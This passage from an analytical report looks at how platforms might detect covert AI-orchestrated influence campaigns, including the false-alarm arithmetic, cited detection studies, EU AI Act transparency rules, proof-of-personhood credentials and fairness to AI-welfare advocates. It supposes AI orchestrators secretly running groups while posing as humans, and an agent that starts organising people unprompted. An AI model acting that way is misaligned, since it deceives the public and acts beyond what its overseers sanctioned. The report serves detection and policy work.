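An online operation that Anthropic linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates had this structure. The person running it funded a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts and called the network's apparent independence its "greatest strategic asset". The closest precedent for in-person events is the Internet Research Agency's payments to American activists. These cases show that the sign occurs in real operations, but not how often it would lead a payment company to the wrong people.

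When one account pays for many local events, the arrangement is probably often legitimate. Trade unions, churches and charities all fund events this way, and a wealthy supporter may quietly help several groups at once. In an honest arrangement, the local organisers usually know who is paying. A payment company can't see this from the transactions, but it can ask the organisers. If twelve organisers each think a different donor supports them, and all the money comes from one account, that is much stronger evidence of deception than the payments alone.

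Gig sites could verify which of their customers are people. Workers on RentAHuman would then at least know whether they were about to carry a sign for a person or for a piece of software.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good test for something rare gives mostly false alarms. Suppose a platform hosts 1,000,000 groups and AI orchestrators secretly run 100 of them. A test catches 90% of the orchestrated groups and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 90 orchestrated groups and 9,999 others, so only about one flagged group in 112 is orchestrated.

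If the rates from the Telegram results applied to these million groups, the meaning-based detector would flag about 3,000 honest groups at its 0.3% error rate and about 166,000 at 16.6%. It would flag the same 80 orchestrated groups in both cases.

Platforms can reduce false alarms by testing the flagged groups again. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, it will still flag 81 of the 90 orchestrated groups but only about 100 of the 9,999 honest ones. About 45% of the groups flagged twice are then orchestrated, which is enough to justify a careful look at each one.

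That calculation depends on the tests making unrelated mistakes, and they probably wouldn't. Honest groups often fail the first test because their members have something in common. They may read the same newsletter, use the same chatbot and have joined in the same week, and all of that will count against them in the second test too. Suppose this is true of one in ten of the 9,999 honest groups that failed the first test, and the second test flags all of them. Both tests would then flag about 1,090 honest groups alongside the 81 orchestrated ones, and the share of correct alarms would fall from 45% to 7%.

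| Test | Orchestrated groups flagged | Honest groups flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second test, unrelated mistakes | 81 | about 100 | 45% |
| Second test, partly shared mistakes | 81 | about 1,090 | 7% |

A study of 26 real, labelled operations by Iannucci and colleagues supports this caution. The researchers looked at seven kinds of action, such as using a hashtag or reposting a message, and tested whether each pair of accounts timed their shared actions more closely than chance would explain. In theory, combining seven equally strong and independent signals should let platforms detect an operation whose signals are about 2.6 times (√7) weaker than they would need to be for detection from a single signal.

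The real gain was smaller. A typical pair of accounts shared only one or two kinds of action, and different parts of an operation used different kinds. When the researchers pooled all seven signals, their method picked out dense groups, but typically only 4 to 22% of the accounts in them belonged to the operation, depending on how the researchers defined chance.

Some single signals worked better, and the best was reposting the same message, with a median F1 score of 0.62. F1 combines the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation with the share of the operation's accounts that get flagged, and a perfect score is 1. But the method was given the number of accounts to look for, which a platform wouldn't have.

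An earlier comparison, *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025), found that combining signals can work quite well for a different purpose. Methods based on one kind of action varied widely in performance. The best group found by a method that combined several kinds contained few outsiders but missed many of the operation's accounts. A platform that wants to avoid accusing honest people might accept missing those accounts.

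The most useful evidence for a second test probably comes from a different company. A shared newsletter can explain why a group's members post the same links, but not why a stranger pays for all their venues. The two tests could still make some of the same mistakes, since a national charity might cause both patterns, but the overlap should be smaller than between two tests that both examine posts.

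### Would labels or proof of personhood help?

Making AI systems identify themselves is one remedy that would not require finding the orchestrator first. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that the duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. The guidelines cover how chatbots and AI agents identify themselves, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*. The law firm Cobalt says that anyone who uses AI professionally to create deepfakes or text on matters of public interest must disclose it.

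Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that in July the EU delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 but kept the transparency duties in place. The one exception was a short grace period, until 2 December 2026, for generative AI systems already on the market to start marking their output in a form that software can read. Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

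A campaign for AI rights would presumably count as a matter of public interest. The consent-software company Usercentrics notes that AI-assisted text is exempt from labeling if a person reviews it before publication, so an advocate who edits a chatbot's draft may not need to label it. The exemption would not cover an AI orchestrator that posts by itself while posing as a person.

The rule won't reveal a secret orchestrator, because someone who hides a campaign is unlikely to label it. But it gives regulators a reason to act that doesn't depend on the opinions a campaign promotes. It also makes honest organising easier, since an AI agent can clearly show that it isn't hiding anything by following the rule.

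A trusted body can check once that someone is a real person and issue a proof-of-personhood credential for them to use online. With suitable cryptography, the holder can prove to a website that they are human without revealing who they are. If each person can get only one credential, a controller can't make a thousand accounts look like a thousand supporters.

Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation more expensive, but they warn of its drawbacks. Millions of people online lack identity documents. Face scans and other biometric checks create privacy risks, and criminals can take over verified accounts. Real-name rules could endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. The researchers therefore suggest letting people verify their identity and still post anonymously.

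A perfect credential could stop fake supporters, but it would not catch the most important case, because people whom an AI orchestrator had sincerely persuaded would all pass. So would people who post whatever an app tells them to. A credential is most useful for counting people, such as the signers of a petition. The #Keep4o organisers might have welcomed one, because it could have shown OpenAI that their signatures came from different people without revealing names that some signers would rather keep private.

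Schroeder and colleagues also propose continuous monitoring for coordinated behaviour, with public audits, and optional "AI shields" that would label suspicious posts or let users hide them. The audits matter because platforms earn money from activity, including fake activity. The shields look riskier. In the example of the million groups, a label based on the first test would be wrong more than 99% of the time, and a small group of real people would struggle to recruit if labelled as possible bots.

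They also propose testing detectors against simulated swarms, which they think may be the only reliable way to see how swarms behave. The Telegram experiment gives reason to doubt this, because detectors that worked on real data failed in the simulation. A simulation can include a campaign for detectors to find, but its ordinary users have to be as varied as real people.

Their plan for an "AI Influence Observatory" fits the evidence better. It would be a network of universities, charities and international bodies that collects evidence and publishes verified reports of incidents. No single company sees all the posts, requests to an AI system and payments, but a shared body could compare them. The observatory would need strict limits on what it collects, or it could become a database of people with unusual political views.

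### How to avoid treating sincere advocates as suspects

People who argue for AI welfare are easy to mistake for bots. Many use chatbots heavily, some name a chatbot as a co-founder, and an AI system could have its own reasons to promote their cause. Critics also gain from calling them bots, because they can then dismiss an argument without answering it. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people may use false accusations of this kind to discredit opponents.

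A platform should never count a group's opinion as a warning sign. If a belief in AI rights adds to the group's suspicion score, the results will confirm whatever the detector's designers already thought of the cause. A simple check is to run the same detector on campaigns for animal shelters, bus routes and retired video games. If it flags AI-welfare groups much more often, the platform should find out why before acting on any alarms. Antonakaki and Ioannidis similarly recommend that anyone who uses meaning-based detectors report the detectors' errors for each community.

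AI developers have a conflict of interest when they judge whether campaigners are real. The #Keep4o campaigners wanted OpenAI to restore a model at its own expense, and OpenAI is one of the companies best placed to tell whether such campaigners are real. A developer can reasonably investigate misuse of its service, but someone independent should review the evidence before the developer publicly calls its critics fake.

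The response should also depend on how much the platform knows:

1. If one sign appears, the platform keeps counting and does nothing to the group.
2. If signs of different kinds appear together, a trained reviewer looks at the case and asks the group who runs it and who pays for it.
3. If there is good evidence of fake accounts, the platform removes those accounts and tells the real members why. The members keep their group and their event pages, and anyone it has wrongly removed can appeal.
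4. If someone has secretly run the whole effort, the platform publishes what it knows about the operator and shares it with other companies. The real members decide whether to carry on.

The third step might have spared the real protesters whose event page Facebook removed in 2018 because of one fake organiser. Leaving the members in place also lets the platform see whether the group empties within a week or keeps meeting after the operator has gone, which is the hardest condition for a real movement to meet.

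If an AI agent organises people openly as an AI, those who join know what they are dealing with, and a social network has little to investigate. The agent's developer may still have a serious problem if nobody asked the agent to start organising.
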